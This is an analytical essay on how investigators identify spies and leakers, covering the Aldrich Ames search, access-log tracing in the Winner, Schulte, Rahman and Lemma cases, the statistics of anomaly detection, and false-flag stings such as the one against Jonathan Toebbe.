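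Such details can make an accusation much more likely to be true. Suppose that one in 100 accusations by former partners is true, and that 80% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones describe secret exchanges convincingly. A report with such a description would then have about a 29% chance of being true. That justifies several weeks of an investigator's time but not suspending anyone, since about seven in ten of the people accused in such reports would be innocent.

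Someone with experience of espionage cases should read each report before anyone closes it, and the office nearest the suspect should see it within days. In the Walker case, both happened only after three months, and as a matter of routine. People who report anonymously need a way to receive replies, and perhaps to negotiate through a lawyer. Whitworth wanted immunity before he gave his name, and newspaper advertisements were a poor way to discuss it.

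Callers will also ask what will happen to the rest of the family. Officials can't honestly promise that a son will escape prison, and hearing this would have kept Barbara silent. Concealing the risk might produce more tips for a while, but other wives would learn of it from newspaper reports of earlier cases. It would be better to explain early that relatives who come forward and cooperate may receive lighter treatment, as long as prosecutors are willing to honour that.

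Rewards may persuade some people to call. *Treason 101* mentions rewards of up to $500,000 for helping to stop espionage, which is 50 times what Barbara demanded from Walker. The same offer could tempt someone in a bitter divorce to make a false accusation, so payment should depend on evidence that investigators find independently of the caller.

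## Unexplained money and the search for Aldrich Ames

Barbara Walker's call gave the FBI a name to investigate, but when the CIA began losing its Soviet sources in 1985, it had no idea who or what was betraying them. Aldrich Ames was arrested almost nine years after his first offer to the Soviet embassy. The fullest public account of the search is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

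Ames had worked full-time for the CIA since 1962. In 1983 he took charge of a branch that checked the security of its Soviet operations, which let him see almost every Soviet case. He also had permission to meet Soviet diplomats in Washington to judge whether they might become sources. One of them was Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist. By April 1985 Ames was worried about debts from his divorce. On 16 April he asked for Chuvakhin at the Soviet embassy and left a letter requesting $50,000 from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Chuvakhin gave him the cash on 17 May. On 13 June Ames handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

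That autumn the CIA learned that the KGB was arresting its sources one after another. The Soviet authorities eventually executed ten of the people Ames had betrayed.

### From lost sources to a list of employees

The CIA could blame some of the losses on Edward Lee Howard, a former trainee whom it had dismissed in 1983 and who fled the country in September 1985. But in mid-1988 officials counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had known of three and might have known of seven more, which left six that he could not have betrayed. Some officers suspected that the KGB had broken into the CIA's communications or its Moscow offices. Others thought each case had failed because of mistakes specific to it.

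An *access list* names everyone who could have known or handled the compromised information. Investigators looking for a spy can draw up a list for each loss and check who appears on all of them. Suppose half of 200 employees knew about each of six lost sources. If the six groups were unrelated, only about three people would have known about all six. In practice, the same supervisors and analysts read many of the files, so the final list is much longer.

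The method also depends on grouping the losses correctly. If investigators include a source who was caught through his own carelessness or betrayed by a second spy, they may clear the guilty person for not having known about that source. The KGB made this harder. It had one arrested source contact someone in the United States as if nothing were wrong. In June 1988 one of its officers gave the CIA innocent explanations for five of the losses, and these explanations took up much of the analysts' time over the next two years.

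For years the CIA hardly used the method. In October 1986 it assigned the lost cases to a task force of four, two of them retired officers brought back to help. They analysed the cases but drew up no formal list of suspects. One official had urged his superiors to "investigate it, not study it". The task force spent much of 1987 examining the theory that Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the US embassy in Moscow, and eventually rejected it.

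A new unit of two CIA officers and two FBI agents finally produced the list in the summer of 1991. They found 198 CIA employees who had known about the compromised cases and chose 29 for priority attention. Choosing the 29 was much less rigorous than identifying the 198. The FBI agents looked mainly at access, while the CIA officers often knew the employees and picked some because of "just some kind of vibes about them". Everyone in the unit listed Ames, but some members suspected other people more. The Senate committee later wrote in its conclusions that he had been at the top of the list, but its own narrative describes a less clear choice.

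### The report about Ames's house

By then the CIA had known about Ames's money for nearly two years. In November 1989 a colleague told its Counterintelligence Center that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had little money when he left for a posting in Rome in 1986, but after returning in 1989 he bought an expensive house in Arlington, Virginia. The colleague knew about the lost sources, that Ames had been aware of them, and that the Colombian family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was not rich.

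The tip was unusually good because it connected new wealth with access to the lost secrets. An investigator learned that Ames's house had cost $540,000 and found no record of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large currency transactions. Two were cash deposits of about $13,000 and $15,000 from 1985 and 1986, and the third was an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107 after Ames came back from Rome.

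The inquiry then stalled. The investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to question a source about a different suspected spy, and then to assess East German intelligence files. In August 1990 a defector reported that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s. The team spent more than a year on this lead before judging it unreliable. In the public abstract of his 1994 report, the CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, estimated that identifying Ames took at least two years longer because the CIA neither let the investigator concentrate on Ames's finances nor found others who could do the work.

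The same investigator had recently spent about a year investigating another employee of the Soviet division who was spending far more than their salary. That person had also had trouble with polygraph examinations, but showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames had let colleagues believe that Rosario's family was wealthy, and that explanation must have seemed more plausible after a similar one had just proved true. In a December 1990 memorandum, the investigator listed the house, a Jaguar worth about $49,500 and the currency transactions, but acknowledged that "there may be a logical explanation".

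The checks that followed made Ames look less suspicious. Credit union records showed that he had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, as an ordinary buyer might. In April 1991 a background investigation found colleagues who thought he lived far beyond his salary. One said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then retracted the remark. The security officer who reviewed these findings saw no sign of espionage. Ames also passed a polygraph that month, given by examiners who had not seen the findings. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable and had once donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The team put the inquiry on hold.

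The report from Bogotá did particular harm because it seemed to confirm Ames's story independently. The CIA had already heard that story in 1984, when Rosario's friends described her family as wealthy during the background check before her marriage. It had not checked the family's finances then either. Ames later said he had expected questions about the house and had a notarised letter ready presenting it as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked.

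### Setting the deposits beside the meetings

In the spring of 1992, the Counterintelligence Center's deputy chief told the investigator to finish the financial inquiry. Two sets of dates that had existed since 1986 were then compared.

The first set was the dates of Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin. In late 1991, a computer search of CIA records had found Ames's reports of some meetings and a 1986 cable relaying an FBI question about others he had not reported. FBI headquarters had no files on these meetings. Well into 1992, officials checked the records of the FBI's Washington field office and found many contacts that Ames had never officially reported. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

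The second set came from banks and credit card companies. The CIA asked for Ames's records under the Right to Financial Privacy Act. It could have done so in 1989, but officials in its security office later said they had not known that. The first replies arrived in June 1992 and showed credit card bills of as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month. In August a bank reported that hundreds of thousands of dollars had entered Ames's accounts since 1985.

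One of the unit's CIA members had been compiling a detailed chronology of Ames's activities. The investigators now compared the deposits with it and found that many matched his meetings with Chuvakhin. Ames had usually split his payments into deposits of less than $10,000 so that the banks would not have to report them to the government. Splitting the payments kept most of the deposits out of the Treasury's records, but it also gave investigators more dates to compare.

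The Senate committee did not publish the matching dates from 1985 and 1986, but it did publish some from the end of Ames's spying, and they show the same pattern. By then, Russia's new foreign intelligence service had taken over from the KGB in paying him.

| Contact with Russian intelligence | Deposits that followed |
|---|---|
| Meeting in Caracas, October 1992 | $86,700 in 12 cash deposits, each under $10,000 |
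| Cash left at a hiding place in the Washington area, about 30 May 1993 | About $22,800 between 1 and 7 June |
| Meetings in Bogotá, 1 and 2 November 1993 | About $43,200 between 3 and 10 November |

A made-up example shows why such a match is strong evidence. Suppose Ames had 14 meetings in 430 days and made eight deposits, six of them on the day of a meeting or in the three days after. Those four-day periods would cover 56 days, or 13% of the total. If the deposits were unrelated to the meetings, the chance of at least six falling in those periods would be about 1 in 9,000. The true odds would be less extreme, because one payment can produce several deposits and investigators may choose how many days to count after seeing the dates, but the match would still be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

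The comparison also tested Ames's explanation for the money, which evidence of his house and Jaguar could not do. Until then, the money could have come from Rosario's family, or even from smuggling drugs or emeralds, as the CIA Inspector General observed in a passage that the Senate committee cites. Payments from those sources would not have matched the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. In October 1992 the unit learned that most of his wire transfers came from an account he held at Credit Suisse in Zurich. In all, he had received about $1 million by wire and made more than $500,000 in cash deposits.

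### The FBI's investigation and the arrest

The unit was now fairly sure of Ames, though others remained under suspicion. Its two FBI members had not formally told their headquarters about him, and a senior member wrote that the unit had no plans to brief the FBI formally. Briefings began only in January 1993. The CIA Inspector General nevertheless called the case a model of cooperation between the two agencies. The Justice Department's Inspector General, however, found that the CIA had failed to refer potentially incriminating information to the FBI in late 1989 and bore the main responsibility for the delay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Cia Blamed For Soviet Spy’s Success*.

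The FBI assembled its own team in March 1993 and soon opened an intensive investigation. A court authorised electronic surveillance of Ames's home and office, and agents put a tracking device in his car. On 25 June they searched his office and found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to the drug-trafficking work he was doing by then. Financial analysts put his unexplained income at $1,326,310.

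The decisive evidence was a torn note in Ames's handwriting about a planned meeting in Bogotá, which agents found in his rubbish on 15 September. According to the CIA Inspector General, officials at both agencies said they had not been certain until then that Ames was a spy. In October agents used a discarded ribbon to recover the text of two documents he had written about CIA staff and operations. They also secretly searched his house and found computer files about payments and hiding places. Agents saw a fresh chalk mark on a mailbox that he used to signal to the Russians. His telephone calls to Rosario from Bogotá in November showed that he had met his handler there.

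The FBI still hoped to catch Ames handing over documents. But he was due to fly to Moscow for a conference in late February 1994, and agents believed they could not postpone the trip without alerting him. They arrested him outside his home on 21 February. He and Rosario pleaded guilty in April. He received a life sentence, and she later received 63 months in prison.

### Analysis or a Russian source?

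The two official accounts from 1994 credit the joint unit with finding Ames. The CIA Inspector General wrote that Ames might never have been identified without the unit's two CIA and two FBI officers. Jeanne Vertefeuille and Sandy Grimes, who were involved in the search, later described the team's work in the book *Circle of Treason*, according to Burgess (2021) in *CIA Traitor Aldrich Ames Pleaded Guilty to Espionage for Russia*.

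The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* gives the rival account. Its unnamed sources said that a former Communist intelligence officer had given the FBI information that allowed it to focus on Ames in May 1993, and that the CIA Inspector General's classified report acknowledged this. Neither the public abstract nor the Senate report mentions such a person, but both leave out classified information, so the omission is only weak evidence against the account.

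The dates help to reconcile the two accounts. In August 1992, the unit matched the deposits to the meetings, nine months before the source reportedly helped. If the newspaper's date is right, the source did not put Ames on the list or prompt the search of his bank records.

The source could still have persuaded the FBI to act. The bureau told the Senate committee that the unit's earlier information on Ames had not met its standard for an intensive investigation, but the committee thought there was enough evidence by October 1992. The unit's final report, in March 1993, concluded that the KGB had a spy in the CIA, but it did not set out the evidence against Ames and named him only in a list of about 40 people with access. A description from a Russian source in May would help explain why the FBI then concentrated on him. The CIA Inspector General attributed the FBI's decision to the "totality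 of the information available", which would cover a source as well as the bank records.

This evidence suggests that analysis identified Ames as the main suspect and that a Russian source probably confirmed it. Detailed official accounts support the first claim, but the second depends on anonymous descriptions of a secret document. The proof came from Ames's own notes and computer files.

The case shows that an organisation can identify a strong suspect after a known loss by using records it already holds and bank statements it can demand. But the search began only because sources had disappeared. If Ames had sold secrets whose loss left no trace, nobody would have had a reason to make an access list.

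### How far money helps with other spies

Ames's money made him unusually easy to find. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he took home $336,164 in salary and spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times as much. His colleagues in Rome talked about his spending, and one knew of telephone bills totalling $5,000 a month.

Most recent offenders leave no trail of unexplained money. In Herbig's post-1990 group, 68% received no payment, or about 46 of 67 people. That figure slightly understates how useful money is as a clue, because the authorities stopped about 19 of the 67 before they passed anything, and most of these had probably not yet earned a payment. Even if all 19 were unpaid, so were 27 of the 48 people who did pass something (56%), and a perfect search for secret income would have missed at least half of the people who did harm. The group also includes leakers, who seldom expect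 payment, so the share of paid offenders among spies alone may be higher.

A paid spy may leave the money abroad. The KGB told Ames in late 1985 that it had set aside $2 million for him, and in November 1993 the Russians said they were still holding $1.9 million. Money they held for him would never have appeared in his bank records. A more patient man could have left most of his other payments in Switzerland until he retired.

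Searching a whole workforce for unexplained wealth also produces many false alarms. If one employee in 20 lives noticeably better than their salary allows, because of an inheritance or a spouse's income, an agency of 10,000 would have 500 people to investigate. A priority list of 29 would include only one or two such people. Unexplained wealth is therefore much more useful for choosing among people who could have caused a known loss than for screening a whole workforce for spies.

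The unit examined the finances of only one of the 29 people on its list, Ames, because he was the only one already reported to have unexplained money. This worked only because a colleague had made that report. If the spy had been someone else on the list who hid his money better, the unit might have spent months establishing that Ames's money came from his in-laws. Requesting records for all 29 at once would have been better, and would also have shown how unusual Ames's deposits were.

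### Financial disclosure since Ames

Congress responded to the case in 1994 by giving agencies new powers to see the financial and travel records of employees with access to classified information. It also required agencies to notify the FBI immediately when they learned that secrets might have been lost to a foreign power. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls this the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed. Intelligence staff also had to start reporting their finances periodically.

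There is little public evidence that disclosure forms have exposed a spy. The CIA's director credited them in the Harold Nicholson case but gave no evidence publicly. As with vetting, a count of convictions would miss anyone whom the forms deterred or who quietly resigned.

A form alone probably would not have caught Ames. He could have declared the house as a gift and attached his notarised letter, and a reviewer might have found that the 1991 report from Bogotá agreed with it. Access to bank records was the more valuable reform because it let investigators check an explanation without relying on the person who gave it. A declaration still helps with this, since it commits an employee to a dated statement of where the money came from. If Ames had named his mother-in-law in writing in 1989, investigators could have asked which of her accounts the $540,000 for the Arlington house had left.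 It had actually come from Ames's own funds at Credit Suisse, through Citibank and an investment fund.

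## Access logs and the tracing of leaked documents

The investigators who found Aldrich Ames pieced together his movements from old cables, reports and bank statements. On a modern classified network, access logs record much of what employees do as they do it, and employers usually keep door records too.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | The words someone typed, even if nothing came up | A person who already knows where the file is |
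| Views | Which account opened a file, and when | Whether the reader memorised the text or photographed the screen |
| Copies | Files moved to a disc, a USB stick or another network | Text retyped or written down by hand |
| Prints | Who printed a file, when and on which machine | What happened to the paper |
| Badge swipes | When a card opened a door | Someone who followed a colleague through |

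A log entry shows which account was used but not who was using it, so investigators combine it with other records. In Brian Regan's case, the FBI compared his computer use with his badge and alarm times.

To trace a leak, investigators list everyone who opened the document, then look for those who also printed it or had contact with the recipient. A complete list of people with access can rule out everyone else, because the leaker must have obtained the document somehow. Investigators can't rule someone out just because they never emailed a newspaper from work, since a leaker could make contact another way.

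### Reality Winner and the six people who printed a report

Reality Winner began work in February 2017 as a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Georgia. Around 9 May she printed a Top Secret report on Russian hacking, and a few days later she mailed it to The Intercept, an online news outlet. According to The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017), the document arrived anonymously, so its journalists could not have named her.

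The Intercept contacted the NSA on 30 May 2017 about a planned story and gave it a copy of the leaked report. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes how investigators traced the leak to Reality Winner. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. The NSA checked who had accessed the report and found that six people had printed it. It examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with The Intercept. Garrick, an FBI agent, questioned her at home on 3 June, and she admitted printing and mailing the report. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

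The emails were weaker evidence than they sound. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* describes them as a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation. Their value as evidence depends on how many innocent employees also wrote to the outlet. Suppose one of the six was the leaker, and a leaker had a 20% chance of having emailed the outlet from work for any reason. If 1% of other employees had done so, the only person among the six with such an email would have an 83% chance of being the leaker. If 5% had, the chance would be 49%. Either probability is high enough to justify an interview, but her confession provided the proof.

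The NSA's own audit showed who had printed the report, so the printer dots that many people believe identified Winner would have added little. Some colour printers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to each page, encoding the machine's serial number and the time of printing. After The Intercept published its scan on 5 June, security researchers found such a pattern and decoded a printing date of 9 May, but by then Winner had confessed. The NSA had held a copy for several days and could have read the dots itself without this appearing in Garrick's affidavit, which he says omits some of what he knew.

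### Joshua Schulte and the deleted logs

Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking tools for the CIA, was much harder to trace because he knew how to administer the system that stored them. His managers had revoked his administrator rights and warned him not to restore them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*, he had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April 2016, after other developers had gone home, he used it to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

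The CIA learned of the theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The thief had copied a backup containing all the published documents, so a list of people who had opened each one would not have helped much, and investigators had to work out which backup had been copied. Prosecutors argued that the published files matched a backup made on 3 March 2016, and that evidence from the server showed someone had opened it on 20 April, while Schulte was working on the system.

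Prosecutors also had to show that few other people could have leaked the documents. In *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020), Patrick Leedom, a government witness, testified that on 16 April 2016 someone replaced all the login keys on one server with a single key and changed the administrative password. Prosecutors argued that Schulte got round these changes four days later by restoring an earlier version of the system, in which his old access still worked.

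The first jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the other eight charges, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former CIA engineer convicted in theft of secret hacking tools and documents* (2022). The defence had argued that network security was so lax that other people could have taken the files, and the long technical reconstruction may have left some jurors in doubt.

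Schulte represented himself at the second trial in 2022. He argued that logs from his workstation showed no external device, which he would have needed to carry the files away, Courthouse News reported. This was much weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the prosecution had evidence that he had deleted logs. The jury convicted him on nine counts. In August 2023 the judge dropped one, for obstruction, but found ample evidence for the four espionage and four hacking counts, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, the 40-year sentence also covered child sexual abuse images, for which a third jury convicted him that September.

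System administrators can reach almost everything, so their names appear on nearly every access list. They routinely copy large amounts of data, so a stolen backup may look like an ordinary one. If several of them share a password, a log shows only that one of the group was active. Some can also edit the logs. An employer can reduce these problems by giving each administrator a separate login and sending a copy of every log to a system those administrators cannot change.

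### Harold Martin and Asif Rahman

Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret material home for about 20 years. In August 2016 an anonymous Twitter account sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. In one, the sender asked to talk to the company's founder and mentioned a "shelf life" of three weeks. About half an hour later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced it was selling NSA hacking tools. According to a 2019 Politico report by Kim Zetter, Kaspersky's researchers traced the account to Martin and told the NSA.

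The FBI searched his home in Maryland that month and seized about 50 terabytes of data, along with documents in his house, shed and car. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to illegally keeping national defence information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers or anyone else, so he was an insider but not a spy or a leaker. The first lead came from his own messages, which looked far more alarming than they would have a month earlier. Nothing in the public account suggests that two decades of access logs led anyone to him.

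Asif Rahman's leak became public almost at once, in October 2024, when two documents about Israel's preparations to attack Iran appeared on the messaging app Telegram. *U.S. government worker charged with leaking classified documents on Israel's plans* (Tucker, 2024) reports that they were attributed to the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and that the United States could share them with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Investigators therefore might have had a very long list of people with access to check. *CIA employee accused of leaking classified info on Israeli attack plans* (Las Vegas Review-Journal) reports that they also had to consider a hack, while other officials worked out who could have seen the documents before they appeared.

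A grand jury indicted Rahman, a CIA analyst, about three weeks after the leak, and the FBI arrested him in Cambodia. He later admitted printing the two documents at work and taking them home. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received just over three years in prison. Officials have not published every step that led to him, but an obvious start would have been to search for anyone who had printed both documents shortly before they appeared.

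### The accusation against Ian Brinksman

Prosecutors are using a similar comparison against Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor whom the FBI arrested on 23 October 2026. They allege he passed classified information to a journalist he was dating, who published it in her newsletter. He has not been convicted, and no jury has heard the evidence.

The CIA referred the case to the FBI, according to its director's statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). The newsletter had described its reporting as based on classified assessments, so publication was probably the first lead. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarises the FBI's affidavit, which cites database logs, phone records, building access records and emails. Brinksman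 allegedly opened five classified reports outside his duties, and five articles contained matching information. No more than six people visited the newsletter's page from the government facility between March and October. Investigators identified only one of them, Brinksman, as having opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

This list of six is a weaker starting point than the one in Winner's case. Someone had to print the creased report she leaked, but a source has no need to read the resulting articles at work, and a careful one would avoid it. Brinksman also had an innocent reason to read them, since he was dating their author. The number of people in the whole agency who had opened all five reports would be more informative, but even that test assumes a single source. Poulson (2026), in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”*, reports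 that an FBI agent could not tell the court whether the articles had used more than one.

The phone records raise a similar problem. Newsbeast's *Έρωτας, διαρροές και κατασκοπεία* (2026), a Greek report that cites the New York Post, counts more than 800 calls between the couple in 2026, some within minutes of his opening a report. If those calls, about 2.7 a day, were spread at random, the couple would have spoken on about 93% of days, so a call on the day he opened a report is almost no evidence of a leak. A call within minutes is stronger evidence, but only if such calls were unusually common after he opened the reports. The agent could not say whether the couple had spoken more often on the days of the alleged leaks.

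Fakti.bg's *FBI Arrests CIA Contractor for Leaking Secrets on Substack* (2026) reports that Brinksman's job included moving data between classified and unclassified systems. This gave him a possible means of removing files but also a legitimate reason to handle them. Poulson reports that agents found no paper documents at Brinksman's home and had barely begun to search his devices. Gosztola's *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (2026) reports that a magistrate ordered his release before trial and a district judge upheld the order. The searches may still produce direct evidence that he passed on secrets, but prosecutors had presented none by the hearing.

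### When nobody publishes the documents

Investigators knew which documents to look up in the cases of Winner, Schulte, Rahman and Jack Teixeira because the documents had been published. Access logs then helped them find the person responsible. When a document goes to a foreign intelligence service instead, the employer may never know which file to check.

The CIA did not notice Schulte's theft of its hacking tools, the largest data breach in its history, for almost 11 months. The system that held the tools did not monitor individual users. A CIA task force reported in 2017 that the agency might still have been unaware of the loss if he had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

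Logs can still help when an informant later supplies a copy of a stolen document, as one did in Regan's case, but only if the employer has kept them. An employer that deletes its logs after a year would have no record of most of what someone who had spied for five years had opened. Storing old logs is cheap compared with investigating without them, though employers need to restrict who can read them.

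### Looking for unusual behaviour automatically

*Anomaly detection* looks for the first lead in the logs themselves. The simplest systems apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert when anyone prints more than 200 pages in a day. Others learn what each person or group of colleagues normally does, then score each day by how far it departs from that pattern.

Researchers have few real spies to test these systems on, so many use artificial logs from Carnegie Mellon University. In one widely used version, 70 of 1,000 simulated employees are malicious. If a system caught all 70 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 88% of the people it flagged would be malicious. In a real workforce of 10,000 with one spy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people along with the spy.

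*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator and colleagues, 2013) describes a more realistic test, which used two months of computer records from about 5,500 employees of a real company. A separate team had inserted invented episodes of insider crime into the records. The best accuracy index was 0.979, above the 0.90 that the National Research Council considered optimistic for polygraph screening.

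Even this would give an investigator little to act on. Among the 50 most suspicious combinations of an employee and a day, malicious ones were 65 times as common as in the data overall. If one of the 5,500 employees was a spy who was active on 20 of the 40 working days, those days would make up 1 in 11,000 of the total. At 65 times that rate, the top 50 would contain an average of only 0.3 of them, so an investigator who checked all 50 would probably find nothing. Newer methods may do better, but good results on artificial logs are weak evidence that they will.

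The false-alarm rate determines whether staff can check every alert. An organisation with 10,000 employees has about 2.5 million employee-days a year. If 0.1% of the days without wrongdoing produced an alert, staff would receive about 2,500 false alarms a year, which one person could check at half an hour each. At 1%, they would receive about 25,000, which would occupy seven or eight people and probably encourage them to dismiss alerts without looking closely.

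Counting each person's alerts helps distinguish spies from innocent employees. At the lower rate, an employee would trigger an average of one alert every four years. If alerts were independent, it would be unlikely that even one innocent person in 10,000 would trigger five in a year, so a spy who did would stand out. In practice, the same administrators and analysts trigger alerts repeatedly because their work is unusual. Comparing them with colleagues in the same job removes some of these false alarms, but only if the employer has enough people doing that job.

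Anomaly detection is better suited to catching sudden bulk copying, or a person who starts reading about subjects unrelated to their work, than a patient spy. A patient spy can avoid standing out, especially one whose job, like Ana Montes's, is to read the secrets they pass on. If someone takes a few files a week from the first month of a job, the system will also treat that as normal.

### Abraham Lemma and the 60-day review

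Abraham Lemma is one of the few spies whose employer found him by examining its own systems, though public accounts describe a one-off review, not an automated alarm. He was an IT contractor in the State Department's intelligence bureau. In mid-April 2023, after Teixeira's arrest, the bureau began a 60-day security review of its Top Secret network. According to the department's statement in ClearanceJobs' *State Department Finds a Mole While Doing a Post Teixeira Review* (2023), the review uncovered information that a contractor might have removed and passed on secrets.

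Lemma had been sending secrets to Ethiopian officials since 2021. He had copied information from at least 85 intelligence reports, most about Ethiopia, according to an FBI affidavit described in Mereja Media's *Former US contractor admits passing secrets to Ethiopian officials during Ethiopia’s war* (2026). His bank account had received more than $55,000 in deposits, some around the times he traveled to Ethiopia or copied reports.

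The department has not disclosed what the reviewers noticed first. Someone in Ethiopia logged in 31 times to accounts linked to Lemma between April and June 2023, including when Lemma was elsewhere, according to CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage*. The dates overlap with the review, so the foreign logins may have led the reviewers to him. But reports differ on whether these were government or personal accounts, and a review of the department's network would probably have missed logins to his personal email.

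Once investigators suspected Lemma, they watched him take notes from Top Secret reports and copy text onto discs labelled unclassified, which he took home. He had removed the classification markings from some of the text, which could defeat a system that scans for them. His handwritten notes would have left no record except that he had viewed the reports. The FBI arrested him in August 2023. He pleaded guilty on 3 November 2026 and agreed to a prison term of 10 to nearly 22 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). The judge is due to sentence him in April 2027.

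A former CIA officer argues in ClearanceJobs that the department's regular insider-risk programme had failed to detect Lemma. The programme may instead have produced an alert that nobody acted on, but either way, he kept his access until the review. His copying should have been easier to spot than Montes's reading, because a computer support worker has little reason to study dozens of reports about one country. An employer could check for that mismatch every few months, without waiting for someone else's leak, by listing the subjects each person reads about and asking managers which ones the job requires.

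## Intercepted offers, undercover stings and spies' own mistakes

An employee who copies a secret may show up in access logs, and still has to get the secret to a foreign government. A foreign service that recruits a spy supplies a handler and a safe way to make contact, but a volunteer has to find a buyer alone, usually by approaching strangers who may be under surveillance or may not want the secret.

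### Why the first approach is risky

According to Herbig, volunteers who began spying after 1990 most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. American counterintelligence officers therefore watch embassies. Taylor and Snow describe close surveillance of known foreign intelligence officers and of hostile states' buildings. They also note that many people suspect the government of monitoring calls and letters to certain embassies.

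By one count, at least 16 people since 1976 telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and then met FBI agents posing as the buyers. The agents took the material and arrested them. One of the callers was Daniel Richardson, a soldier whom the Army had demoted from tank instructor to tool room manager in 1987. The FBI intercepted his call, and at a meeting he gave supposed KGB officers a training manual and circuitry from an M-1 tank.

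Some such approaches succeeded, although Taylor and Snow write as if all of them failed. Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 and spied for almost nine years. The 16 therefore include only failures, and there is no matching count of successes. Herbig's figures imply that the authorities stopped fewer than half of the known volunteers who began after 1990, and counting undiscovered volunteers would lower that share.

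Even if nobody is watching, the recipient may report the offer. A foreign official who opens an unsolicited package can't tell whether the sender is genuine or an American agent trying to expose intelligence officers. The official's government may also value its relations with Washington more than the secrets.

To overcome these doubts, volunteers usually send a sample and a way to reply, as Brian Regan did. If investigators get the package, they can use the sample to help trace the sender and the reply address to write back posing as the buyer.

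### How a false-flag sting works

In a *false-flag sting*, investigators pose as officers of the foreign service that the suspect wants to work for or already serves. They answer his offer, or approach him with a message in the name of the service he is thought to have worked for. They then have to win his trust, perhaps with a small payment or a detail that only the real service should know. Next they ask for documents and choose a place where they can film him dropping them off. Experts check that the documents are secret, and paying him helps to show that he knew he was selling them. The investigators arrest him when they have enough proof, or sooner if he might flee or find another buyer.

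The defendant may argue that the government entrapped him. Under American federal law, entrapment means that the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. Merely giving someone an opportunity is not entrapment. If there is evidence of inducement, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was ready to commit the crime before agents first approached him. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered child pornography after agents spent 26 months sending him invented mailings.

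An unsolicited offer to a foreign government is strong evidence that the suspect was ready to spy, because he made it before any agent had spoken to him. Testing employees at random would be much harder to defend. Suppose agents posing as Russians approached 100,000 cleared employees and 100 accepted. If only ten of those would ever have looked for a buyer themselves, the other 90 would have become criminals only because of the test. Stings work best when investigators already have a reason to suspect someone.

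### Jonathan Toebbe and the signal in Washington

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, was careful in trying to sell Navy documents but chose his buyer badly. On 1 April 2020, calling himself Alice, he posted a package of the documents to a foreign government, with a letter for its military intelligence agency and a memory card with instructions for replying by encrypted email.

The country was Brazil, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Toebbe appears to have thought it immoral to sell to an adversary such as Russia or China. Brazil was friendly to the United States, could afford the secrets and had been trying to develop a nuclear submarine since 1978. But a friendly country also had more to lose by buying them. A senior Brazilian official told the Times that Brazil had cooperated with investigators because of its partnership with the United States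 and its intelligence service's good relations with the CIA.

The FBI's representative in the country obtained the package on 20 December 2020, more than eight months after it was postmarked, according to the affidavit of FBI agent Justin Van Tromp. Neither account explains the delay. On 26 December, an undercover agent wrote to "Alice" as if from the buyer.

Toebbe recognized the danger. He refused to meet anyone, worried that the serial numbers of banknotes might have been recorded, and wrote that an adversary might have intercepted his first message and be trying to expose him. He asked for a signal that would prove the buyer's identity, such as a flag on the roof. Over a holiday weekend in May 2021, the FBI placed a signal at a Brazilian government building in Washington. Toebbe saw it and agreed to continue. He correctly believed that the FBI could hardly use the building without Brazil's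 consent, but he had not considered that Brazil might give it.

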